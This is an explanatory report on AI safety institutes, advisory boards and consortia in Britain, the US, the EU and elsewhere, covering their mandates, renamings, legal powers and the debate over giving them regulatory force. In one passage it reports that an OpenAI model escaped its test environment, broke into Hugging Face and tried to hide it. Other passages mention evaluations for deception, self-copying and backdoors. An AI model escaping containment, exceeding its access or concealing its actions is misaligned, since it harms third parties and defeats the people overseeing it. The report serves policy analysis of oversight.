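# AI safety institutes, advisory boards and industry consortia: mandates, members and independence

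## What safety institutes, advisory boards and industry consortia are

Since 2023, governments have used AI safety institutes, advisory boards and industry consortia to learn what the most capable artificial intelligence models can do. An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually with no power to regulate them. An advisory board is a group of outside members who advise the government or institute that appointed them but have no power to make decisions. An industry consortium is a standing arrangement in which companies, often with universities and civil society groups, do joint technical work with a government body or among themselves.

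Safety institutes, advisory boards and industry consortia all resemble older kinds of organisation. An institute can be mistaken for a regulator, a standards organisation or a private testing firm, and a consortium for a trade association. In most cases, the differences lie in who appoints the people in charge, what the body may require of others, and what it produces. The government appoints the head of a car-safety regulator, which may require manufacturers to meet a standard and produces binding rules. The government also appoints the head of a safety institute, but the institute may require almost nothing of others.

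### Frontier models, evaluations and voluntary agreements

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, answer a chemistry question and draft a letter, so nobody can list all its uses or misuses in advance. A model at the frontier in 2023 would be far behind it now. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the first such institute, acknowledges that people dispute the term "frontier". The paper also allows the institute to examine a narrow system, built for a single task, if it has a high potential for harm.

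A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model by someone outside the developer before the model's release. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* (Kore and Dhawan) describes four kinds. Evaluators can run the model automatically through large sets of tasks and score the results. They can attack it to draw out harmful output or unsafe behaviour, which is called red-teaming. They can measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Or they can give it tools and some autonomy and watch how it carries out a task. The British institute's founding paper lists what such tests should look for: help to criminals and weapon-makers, harms to society such as bias and manipulation, weak safeguards, and signs that people could lose control of a system, such as an ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

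These evaluations do not certify that a model is safe. The UK government wrote that its institute would not designate any system as "safe" or be responsible for release decisions, and it warned that evaluations might miss the upper limit of what a model can do. Kore and Dhawan also report an objection from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, that small changes to a product built on a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably. An evaluation result may therefore not hold for the version that customers later use.

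Under a voluntary agreement, a developer gives an institute access to a model without being legally required to. The developer can decline to sign, or stop giving access later. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute cannot legally compel companies to share models and relies on the goodwill of the leading developers. The American institute works the same way. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators among the institute's tasks on its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

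An institute can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, because the developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download, but it can do so only after the release. The US centre assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyberattacks and reported that the two performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier.

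### Safety institutes and the bodies they resemble

The usual definition of an AI safety institute comes from *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, in which the think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) compared the British, American and Japanese bodies in 2024. All three were technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, rather than general responsibility for AI in their country, and none had regulatory powers. IAPS sorted their work into research, standards and cooperation, with safety evaluations at the centre.

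Ministers and senior officials choose the leaders of safety institutes. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (September 2026) included statements from the prime minister and the AI minister. In the United States, the head of NIST is also acting director of the country's AI safety centre after a year of upheaval there, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

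Britain's institute is a fair example of what such bodies may demand of developers. It evaluates models but cannot order a developer to withhold one. In the Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models and appealed to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

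Safety institutes produce knowledge and the tools for getting it. The British institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, according to the Australian blog hey.paris. In May 2024 it released Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations, which other governments, companies and academics now use. The American centre also writes guidance, and NIST is taking public comment until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft on how to measure uplift. The centre also used to publish its assessments of particular models, but it stopped in 2026, and Congress began asking why in August.

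Safety institutes are not regulators, although people most often mistake them for one. The Associated Press drew a comparison with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose staff crash cars into walls, analyse the damage, share the data with the public and prescribe national standards. A safety institute does the equivalent of the crash test and may publish the data, but it cannot prescribe standards. The UK government stated in its institute's founding paper that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation".

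The EU AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, is not a typical safety institute. It belongs to the same international network as the institutes, and one of its units does similar safety work. But *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that the Office can also request information from model providers and apply sanctions. In *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, the think tank CFG (the Centre for Future Generations) argues that the Office is not a safety institute. It says that the Commission gave the Office that role after the fact, that its remit is wider than any other body's, and that companies might find it hard to trust an evaluator that can also punish them. The OECD essay points out an advantage, which is that the Office has legal guarantees of access to models that most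 institutes lack. Both points are right, and the Office is best understood as a regulator with a small safety institute inside it.

Kore and Dhawan report that some critics suspect governments of using institutes to delay or replace binding rules, while defenders see the institutes as the technical groundwork that good rules need. The British government took the defenders' view in 2023, when it wrote that understanding the risks came first and would then inform regulation. Three years later, Britain's institute still cannot compel a company to hand over a model. This gives the critics some support, but it doesn't prove that Britain would have legislated sooner without an institute.

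A standards organisation is easier to distinguish from a safety institute, at least in principle. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission run a joint committee on AI, to which national standards bodies send delegates. The delegates negotiate documents that describe how to do something, which bind nobody until a law, a contract or a large customer requires them. The committee does not test models, whereas an institute may help write a method and its staff also apply it to named products. The two still overlap. IAPS records the complaint that institutes duplicate existing standards bodies, and the American centre sits inside a measurement agency and is tasked with helping industry develop voluntary standards.

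Private evaluators are companies or non-profits that choose their own leaders, get access to models by contract or invitation, and write reports or build benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). In 2023 the UK government gave two reasons for a state to do this work itself. First, most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Second, tests that bear on national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold. Only the second reason requires a government body, because the first supports evaluation by any honest outsider, public or private.

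Public safety institutes and private firms work together. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the private company Scale AI, in partnership with the US centre, released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry.

### Advisory boards

An advisory board has no power to demand anything. Whoever wants the advice appoints the members and can ignore them. The most the members can do is resign, whereas a company's directors can dismiss its chief executive. Britain's AI Security Institute inherited its advisory board from the taskforce that preceded it. The institute describes the members as leaders in national security and machine learning, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the most cited researchers in the field.

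A board produces advice, which the public may never see. Some advisory bodies, though, exist to publish. Members of a scientific panel sit as individual experts to assess evidence, not to represent anyone's interests. The UK government used both individual experts and representatives in November 2023, when it commissioned Bengio to lead an international "State of the Science" report on advanced AI. Leading academics would write the text, supported by a separate Expert Advisory Panel of representatives from the countries at that month's summit. The report was to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations, a narrow brief that governments with opposed policies could all accept.

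An advisory board can be separate from a safety institute. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported a White House statement that President Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from the Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council advises the president directly and is separate from the group in the Commerce Department that measures AI models.

### Industry consortia

NIST runs the largest consortium. It began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, alongside the US institute, and grew to more than 290 members. NIST has since refocused it on AI innovation and adoption, with six task groups on different aspects of measurement and evaluation. Members join by signing a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the US contract under which an outside organisation works with a federal laboratory. So NIST sets the programme, each company decides whom to send,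 and neither can demand more than the contract provides.

A trade association speaks for the members who pay for it, while a consortium is supposed to produce methods and measurements. techUK, for example, is a trade association that represents British technology companies. When the British institute published a research agenda in May 2025, techUK published a summary, *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). This is typical of trade associations, which explain government to companies and companies to government. But the same firms can belong to both kinds of body, and a consortium could produce a way of measuring risk that happens to favour their products, which would be both a technical document and a lobbying success. The third question of the test identifies a consortium that produces only position papers, but it will not detect this problem.

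Companies also form consortia among themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to collaborate on safety research and good practice. It resembles a trade association in that no public body appoints its leaders, but the work it says it produces is technical.

One argument for state involvement is that competition law and concerns about intellectual property limit what rival developers can tell each other. The UK government noted these limits in the founding paper for its safety institute, and proposed the institute as a trusted intermediary that could pass on information responsibly.

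### How the institutes began

Safety institutes follow a British model. In April 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI, soon called the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. Under the investor Ian Hogarth, it hired researchers into the centre of government. According to Kore and Dhawan, Sunak also got the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to promise access to their models before release.

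That November the government held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The research team became the core of the institute, while the taskforce's other jobs, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed with the science and technology department. The companies had promised access to the taskforce, but in the institute's founding paper the government wrote only that it "will seek" the same access for the institute, which therefore depended on the companies volunteering it again.

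The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same month, inside NIST and under an executive order from President Biden. Japan followed in February 2024 with an institute inside its Information-technology Promotion Agency. In August 2024, the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models.

In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes in an international network, although the OECD essay listed France, Italy, Germany and Australia as members that had yet to announce a dedicated body. Some governments created new institutes, while others gave the role to existing organisations. Singapore used its Digital Trust Centre, which dated from 2022, and the European Commission used the AI Office. CFG found that new institutes, especially the British one, seemed to get started faster.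 But Singapore's centre had already red-teamed a frontier model by then, so an existing organisation could also move quickly.

Korea and Canada opened institutes in November 2024, and India announced one in January 2025. A group of Chinese research organisations presented a counterpart at the Paris summit that February. Australia's government promised A$29.9 million for one in November 2025. At the time, hey.paris questioned what testing before deployment could mean in a country that imports its models, since an Australian test looks more like documentation than prevention if the rest of the world already has the product.

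### The bodies in late 2026

Several of these bodies have changed their names, mostly because governments reconsidered their purpose. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it took its present name, which includes the president's preferred term, "super intelligence".

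The British institute's parent department has also changed or is changing. The Cabinet Office announced in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that the government would break up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and move the institute to the Cabinet Office. In October the institute's website still named the old department, but the Cabinet Office was already issuing the institute's news, so the table lists the Cabinet Office as the parent. The American centre remains part of NIST, though Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials were to move.

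The British and American rows are current as of autumn 2026. The EU, Japanese and Singaporean rows are based mainly on CFG's 2024 survey. The other rows describe each body as its government or founders first presented it in 2024 or 2025, so its name or parent body may have changed since.

| Jurisdiction | Name | Parent body | Founded | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office (transfer announced July 2026) | 2023 | None; voluntary agreements |
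| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST, Department of Commerce | 2023 | None; voluntary agreements |
| EU | EU AI Office | European Commission, directorate-general for communications networks and technology | 2024 | Can request information and apply sanctions under the EU AI Act |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | 2024 | None |
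| Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 2024 | None |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute, built on the Digital Trust Centre | Infocomm Media Development Authority | 2022 as the Centre; institute since 2024 | None |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | 2024 | None |
| France | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, with the economy ministry | 2025, after an evaluation centre of 2024 | None |
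| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission, Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | 2025 | None |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Announced 2025, to open in early 2026 | None |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | No single parent; a network of research institutes and universities | 2025 | None; the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services |

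Developers in countries marked "None" in the last column may still be subject to AI law. China is the clearest example, since its internet regulator vets public chatbots before launch, while the association that meets foreign institutes has no authority over anyone.

A government that wants an AI safety institute must first decide the institute's purpose, and then its legal basis, its budget and whom it reports to. It must hire technical staff who can test models without being too beholden to the companies that make them, and it must get access to those models before release. It then has to choose advisers, set the terms on which industry and foreign institutes take part, and find a way to check whether the institute is independent and whether anyone acts on its findings.

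## Choosing what the institute is for

An institute's mandate can include five kinds of work: testing models, research, writing guidelines and standards, advising ministers, and enforcing rules. Most governments chose several. The choice matters because the same small group of specialists has to do all the work, and because some kinds of work make others harder.

### The five functions

An institute that tests models needs access to them, a great deal of computing power and people who are good at making software misbehave. Where the law gives it no right to see a model, it also needs the developers' goodwill. This narrows what else it can do, because it is hard to publish a damning report on a company and then ask the same company for an unreleased model.

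Researchers need time and some freedom to choose their questions. An institute can do both research and testing, but they need the same scientists. If ministers expect a report on every major release, the companies' release dates determine the research timetable.

Guidelines and standards require consultation because companies and foreign governments rarely adopt a method they had no chance to comment on. The work is therefore slow and public, and it cannot openly rely on classified tests. It can also compromise an institute's role as a tester, since an institute that has helped companies write a voluntary standard will find it awkward to announce later that a model meeting the standard is dangerous.

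An institute that advises ministers needs to be close to them and have their trust, and in exchange for that access it gives up most of its freedom to criticise the government in public. On 29 November 2026 the UK institute told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read the passage aloud the next day to the Liaison Committee, the committee chairs who question the prime minister (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The public saw the letter because Burnham asked the institute to publish it (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

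Enforcement needs a statute, investigators, lawyers and a route of appeal. It rules out much informal cooperation, because a developer's engineers will speak less freely to someone who can fine their employer. It also raises the standard of proof, because a regulator who blocks a product must be ready to defend the finding in court, whereas a researcher can publish a tentative result with its margin of error.

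### Four written mandates

In its founding paper, the UK government gave the UK institute an unusual mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unforeseen advances in AI. The launch announcement, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, described a bolder mission to "prevent surprise". According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Safety Institute overview*, the institute would build "sociotechnical infrastructure" for studying the dangers of advanced AI and making governance of the technology possible. Rough (2026), in the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety*, explains that a sociotechnical approach examines an AI system together with the society, politics and culture around it.

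"Surprise" is an unusual word in a mandate, but it is useful because it makes early warning the measure of success. The institute's record on that measure is mixed. In November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office wrote that models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected". But the institute itself gave Burnham the warning about AI systems that build their successors, which is what its founders wanted it to do.

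The AI Security Institute now says its mission is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding" of the risks of advanced AI, and that it also develops and tests mitigations. Its mission description no longer includes the words "sociotechnical" or "governance".

The American mandate changed more. When the Commerce Department announced the US institute on 1 November 2023, it put standards first. The institute would "facilitate the development of standards for safety, security, and testing" of AI models, write standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places for researchers to "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts". "Known impacts" could include bias and discrimination, which NIST already studied.

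The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) set out the replacement in June 2025. It uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. The renamed centre would be "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research. It would develop guidelines, help industry with voluntary standards, and lead unclassified evaluations that "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, follow the international competition in AI, and look for backdoors in foreign models. Abroad, it would represent the United States "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

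The word "demonstrable" matters most in that list. A team can demonstrate today that a model finds a software flaw, but not that a future model will escape its operators' control. A cautious director could read the mandate as excluding the risk of future loss of control, though the words "such as" leave the list open.

The EU AI Act sets the mandate of the EU AI Office. It defines the Office as the European Commission's function of contributing to the "implementation, monitoring and supervision" of AI systems and general-purpose models, and tasks it with developing the Union's expertise in AI. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". Besides the Office's power to demand access, the Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the provider up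 to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also wrote the country's institute into law but did not give it powers of this kind. The Act describes AI safety as protecting people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI and maintaining a basis for trust in a society that uses it. It tasks the institute with defining and analysing risks, studying policy, evaluation methods and standards, and cooperating with other countries. Developers of the largest systems answer to the science ministry for their risk-management duties, and the institute supports that work.

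| Mandate | Main purpose | Risks in scope | Standards work | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 | Minimise surprise from advances in AI | Misuse, harms to society, weak safeguards, loss of control | Minor | None |
| UK, since 2025 | Give governments a scientific understanding of the risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime, loss of control | Proposals for international standards, from November 2026 | None |
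| US, 2023 | Standards and testing for AI safety | Emerging risks and known impacts | Central | None |
| US, 2025 | Industry's point of contact for testing and research | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign backdoors | Voluntary standards; US dominance of international ones | None |
| EU AI Office | Carry out and supervise the AI Act | Health, safety, security, fundamental rights, society | Codes of practice | Orders and fines, through the Commission |
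| Korea | Protect life, body, property and trust | For the institute to define and analyse | Research on standards | None; the ministry enforces |

Suppose a new model gives substantial help with making a nerve agent and also ranks job applicants differently by race. The British and American bodies would test whether the model helps with the nerve agent and tell the developer and their own governments what they found. Under their 2025 mandates, they probably wouldn't examine the racial bias. The Korean institute could study both problems, but any action would have to come from the ministry. Only the EU AI Office could both study the two problems and start a process that ends with an order to the company.

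### "Safety" becomes "security" in Britain

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British institute's change of name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained it in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. He wrote that "security" better described a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that it matched what the public would expect of such a body. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which would stay with his department under its Fairness Innovation Challenge scheme and its work on AI assurance.

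Kyle also added to the institute's work. He created a criminal misuse team to operate with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Loss of control stayed in scope, and Kyle's letter cites the International AI Safety Report on the possibility that risks will come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

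The government originally promised a wider remit for the institute, then withdrew that promise. eWeek reported that the institute's stated goal at its launch in 2023 was to "explore all the risks", including social harms, and the founding paper listed bias among the things to test for. Yet in a written statement to the Commons, Kyle (2025) said that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, likewise said that its focus "from the start has been on security" (Fortune, 2025). He may well have been right about how the staff spent their time, but the stated remit was broader.

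Critics noticed the gap at once. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute and others objected, while Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". In January 2026, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, was still complaining that the government had "inexplicably" renamed the institute and muddled "two distinct concepts", according to *AI Systems* (2026), a record of the debate on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary proceedings.

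The focus on "security" has not so far crowded out the older worry about uncontrollable AI, as some feared it would. The November 2026 letter that alarmed Burnham was about that worry, specifically that companies are using AI to build their next models and that people may drop out of the process. The focus on security did crowd out bias and discrimination, as Kyle had announced.

### "Safety" becomes "standards and innovation" in the United States

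Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave a more political reason. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would no longer be limited by "these standards". In the next sentence, he promised that commercial systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory" in a piece for the Harvard Kennedy School the day after, and saw the change as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

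A month later, Carvao (2025) took a stronger view, calling the renaming a pivot between two visions of AI governance, one concerned with long-term risk and public accountability and the other with "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, took the opposite view. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. Campaigners who want an agency to survive have a motive to describe the change this way, since it gives the new leadership a reason to continue the agency's work.

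The list of functions supports both readings. The voluntary agreements and the testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks continued, but the authentication of AI-generated content and the "known impacts" of 2023 were no longer on the list. NIST (2025) told its outside advisers in June that the centre would "continue to operate within NIST". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities.

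The duties the centre gained are more troubling than those it lost. The same office now evaluates American companies' models, serves as those companies' main contact in government, and argues their case against foreign regulation. It also evaluates Chinese models while charged with tracking the competition with China. Its measurements may be sound, but readers in Brussels or Seoul have reason to question how it chooses what to measure. A British finding that a Chinese model is vulnerable to attack would be easier to believe abroad, because the British institute's mandate gives it less to gain from that result.

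### Severe risks only, or a wider remit

One argument for a narrow remit is that few people can test whether a model helps with a pathogen, and auditing recruitment tools would take them away from that work. Another is that a narrow remit helps an institute survive politically. Kyle stressed that the institute did not decide "what counts as bias and discrimination", and Lutnick's complaint about censorship shows how an institute that does rule on such questions can lose political support at the next election. Governments with quite different politics have supported testing models for weapons and hacking skills.

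Other bodies also exist to deal with everyday harms. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written answer of February 2026 that, for most AI systems, regulation should take place at the point of use (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The financial regulator would then oversee a bank's use of AI, and employment law would cover an employer's. The institute supplies those regulators with knowledge. A government witness told a parliamentary committee that the institute often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator, according to a transcript published by the UK Parliament.

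The other bodies leave gaps in oversight. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reported that at least 13 British regulators have some remit for AI and none is dedicated to it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes uses of AI that fall into these gaps: software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, tools that flag workers for discipline without good cause, sexualised deepfakes, and face recognition without consent. The committee found that developers can too easily pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often poorly placed to spot faults. It called for an AI Bill and a new regulator to protect human rights.

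Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes British legislators as caught between preventing future catastrophe and dealing with present harm. An institute can divide the work more practically by where the evidence is found. A laboratory can test whether a model can help to make a nerve agent, because that depends largely on the model. To find out whether a recruitment tool discriminates, investigators have to go to the employer, because the answer depends on the employer's data, the job and what the manager does with the score. The same is true of most consumer and workplace harms.

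The division is imprecise. As Rough points out, bias can enter through the training data, before any employer uses the model, and every product built on the model may then inherit it. An institute that already has access to the model could check for this with little extra work. Clement-Jones wants a broader definition of safety that includes financial, societal and reputational harm. This would turn a specialised laboratory into a general AI watchdog, a job that a staff of a few hundred would do badly.

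A narrow remit is therefore the better choice for the institute, provided somebody else does the work it gives up. Britain has not met this condition. Kyle gave responsibility for bias to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government broke up in July 2026. The first sign that a narrow mandate has failed will come from people who have a complaint about an AI system and nobody to take it to, even if the institute's reports are excellent.

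Overlap with standards bodies raises the same problem of how to divide the work. The U.S. Department of Commerce told the centre to write its guidelines jointly with other parts of NIST, and to leave much of the work on voluntary standards to a partnership with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which did that work before the centre existed. Two teams in one agency can at least agree easily on who does what. Britain has no such arrangement, and its institute moved into the field late. Burnham's office announced that it would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. The institute's involvement is defensible for test methods, which change faster than a formal standards committee can meet. But it would duplicate existing work if it went on to write management standards, which the international committees already produce.

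### Should the tester also regulate?

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". As Rough records, the government had introduced no such legislation by October 2026. In the summer of 2026, AI agents acted well beyond their operators' intentions in several high-profile incidents. In one, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment during an internal evaluation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide what it had done. Regulation at the point of use cannot cover an event like this, because the model had no customers yet.

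*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, gives the most detailed British answer to the question of what the institute is for. The committee, which has eleven MPs from three parties, began its hearings in October with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then heard from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and after them from the institute itself (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

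The MPs argue that Britain will gain little from AI unless people trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. They list ten gaps. Britain has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable. It has no statutory right of access to models, no independent check on companies' safety claims, and no adequate control over training and internal use. It does not require safety evidence before release or the reporting of incidents, and it has no power to restrict or halt deployment. It also has too few safeguards for irreversible releases, weak liability rules, and poor protection for whistleblowers.

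The committee praises the institute highly but says that "AISI is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation made the institute's work possible, but it does not guarantee access to models before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee wants a separate regulator that can pause training and stop releases. It thinks a government that answers to Parliament should decide how much risk society should accept.

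Several arguments favour this separation. Developers show the institute things they would hesitate to show an enforcer, and the committee wants to protect that cooperation. Scientists can report doubts more freely when no legal order depends on what they say. A separate tester can also criticise the regulator. In American aviation, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can only make recommendations. Congress made the board fully independent in 1974 because an investigator may have to conclude that the regulator was at fault.

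There is still a good case for one combined body. The American Food and Drug Administration both assesses the evidence on a medicine and decides whether a company may sell it, and few people would want to split those jobs between two agencies. Two AI bodies would compete for the same scarce specialists and need time to pass findings between them, when a company may go from final tests to release in weeks. The EU AI Office does both jobs, which avoids the handover but may make companies trust it less.

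The value of separating the tester from the regulator depends heavily on what the tester must report. Developers will treat an institute that has to pass on everything as the regulator's laboratory, and most of the benefit of separation disappears. If the institute may pass on nothing, the regulator must repeat the tests or decide without the results. Developers' goodwill also matters less once a regulator can compel access. The argument that separation encourages cooperation is therefore weaker than it looks, but the argument that somebody should be free to criticise the regulator still holds. That is probably reason enough for Britain, which already has a respected tester, to keep the two separate. A country starting from nothing, with twenty specialists to hire, would do better to put them all in one organisation and give the scientists the right to publish.

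Some politicians want neither design. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a member of the previous Conservative government opposed a single AI regulator, preferring that existing regulators apply common principles, and called the institute "the thing that we are doing well" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By October the minister sounded less open, and told the Labour conference that there was no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese reports Narayan's reason, which was that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that this overstated the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material mainly risks a civil suit. A larger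 weakness in the argument is that British copyright law does little about models trained in the United States or China, where most of the leading ones come from.

The government has not yet formally replied to the committee, but on 30 November Burnham set out four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI for good. Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Burnham that they echoed much of its report. They address the gaps the report identified in incident reporting and independent verification, and Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. But the principles don't include a regulator or a legal power to stop a release. Burnham plans to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee,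 so the formal reply is due in January.

In October the government sought powers by another route, adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and penalise those that refuse. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explains that the clause could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, say, an energy company used its model. Smith objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine the clause, and that friction of this kind already reduces Britain's access to models: companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases there compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. The bill had not passed by the end of November. If it passes, Britain could separate the tester from the enforcer without creating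 a regulator, because ministers would hold the powers themselves.

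## Giving the institute a legal basis, a budget and a chain of command

A minister can set up an institute inside a department in a few weeks, without a vote, but a later minister can rename, move or close it just as quickly. A parliament may need a year or more to create a body by statute, but a later government then needs a parliamentary majority to abolish it. Britain and the United States both used the faster method in 2023, setting up their institutes inside departments. Each institute has since had a new name and new superiors, without a vote in either legislature.

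### Where an institute can sit

The UK institute is a directorate of a ministry, so in law it is little more than a named group of civil servants. The prime minister decides which departments exist, and ministers organise them much as they like. The government needs a formal order to transfer duties that a department has under an Act of Parliament, but the institute has no such duties. Peter Kyle could therefore rename it with an announcement at a conference in Munich. *UK AI Security Institute established*, a notice from ADS, the trade association for British aerospace and defence companies, shows that he also added a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to the institute's work at the same time.

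The US centre is a unit of NIST, a standards agency that Congress created by statute, but Congress has never passed a law establishing the centre itself. The Commerce Department set up the original institute under President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order on his first day in office in January 2025, but the institute stayed open because the commerce secretary did not need the order to run a unit of NIST. The secretary could also have closed it that day. Congress has control through NIST's funding, which it votes on each year.

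The EU AI Office is part of a regulator, the European Commission, which created it by its own decision in January 2024 and could rename or reorganise it the same way. The Office's powers over developers are much harder to remove because they come from the AI Act, which only the European Parliament and the member states' governments can change, acting together on a Commission proposal. If the Commission dissolved the Office, another part of the Commission would have to do its work.

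South Korea put its institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), which already had laboratories, a payroll and a system for buying equipment. A host like this saves a new institute a year or two of administrative work. It can also create a conflict of interest, because ETRI develops AI technology itself. Korea's AI Basic Act gives the institute a limited legal basis, since it allows the science minister to run a safety institute but does not require it.

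| Arrangement | Example | Who can rename or move it | Who controls the money | How it could close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directorate of a ministry | UK institute | Prime minister or responsible minister, by announcement | The Treasury, in spending reviews; Parliament votes on departmental totals | Ministerial decision |
| Unit of a standards agency | US centre | Commerce secretary, by announcement | Congress, in NIST's annual appropriation | Secretary's decision, or Congress ending the money |
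| Part of a regulator | EU AI Office | European Commission, by its own decision | European Parliament and member states, in the EU budget | Commission decision for the Office; change to the AI Act for its functions |
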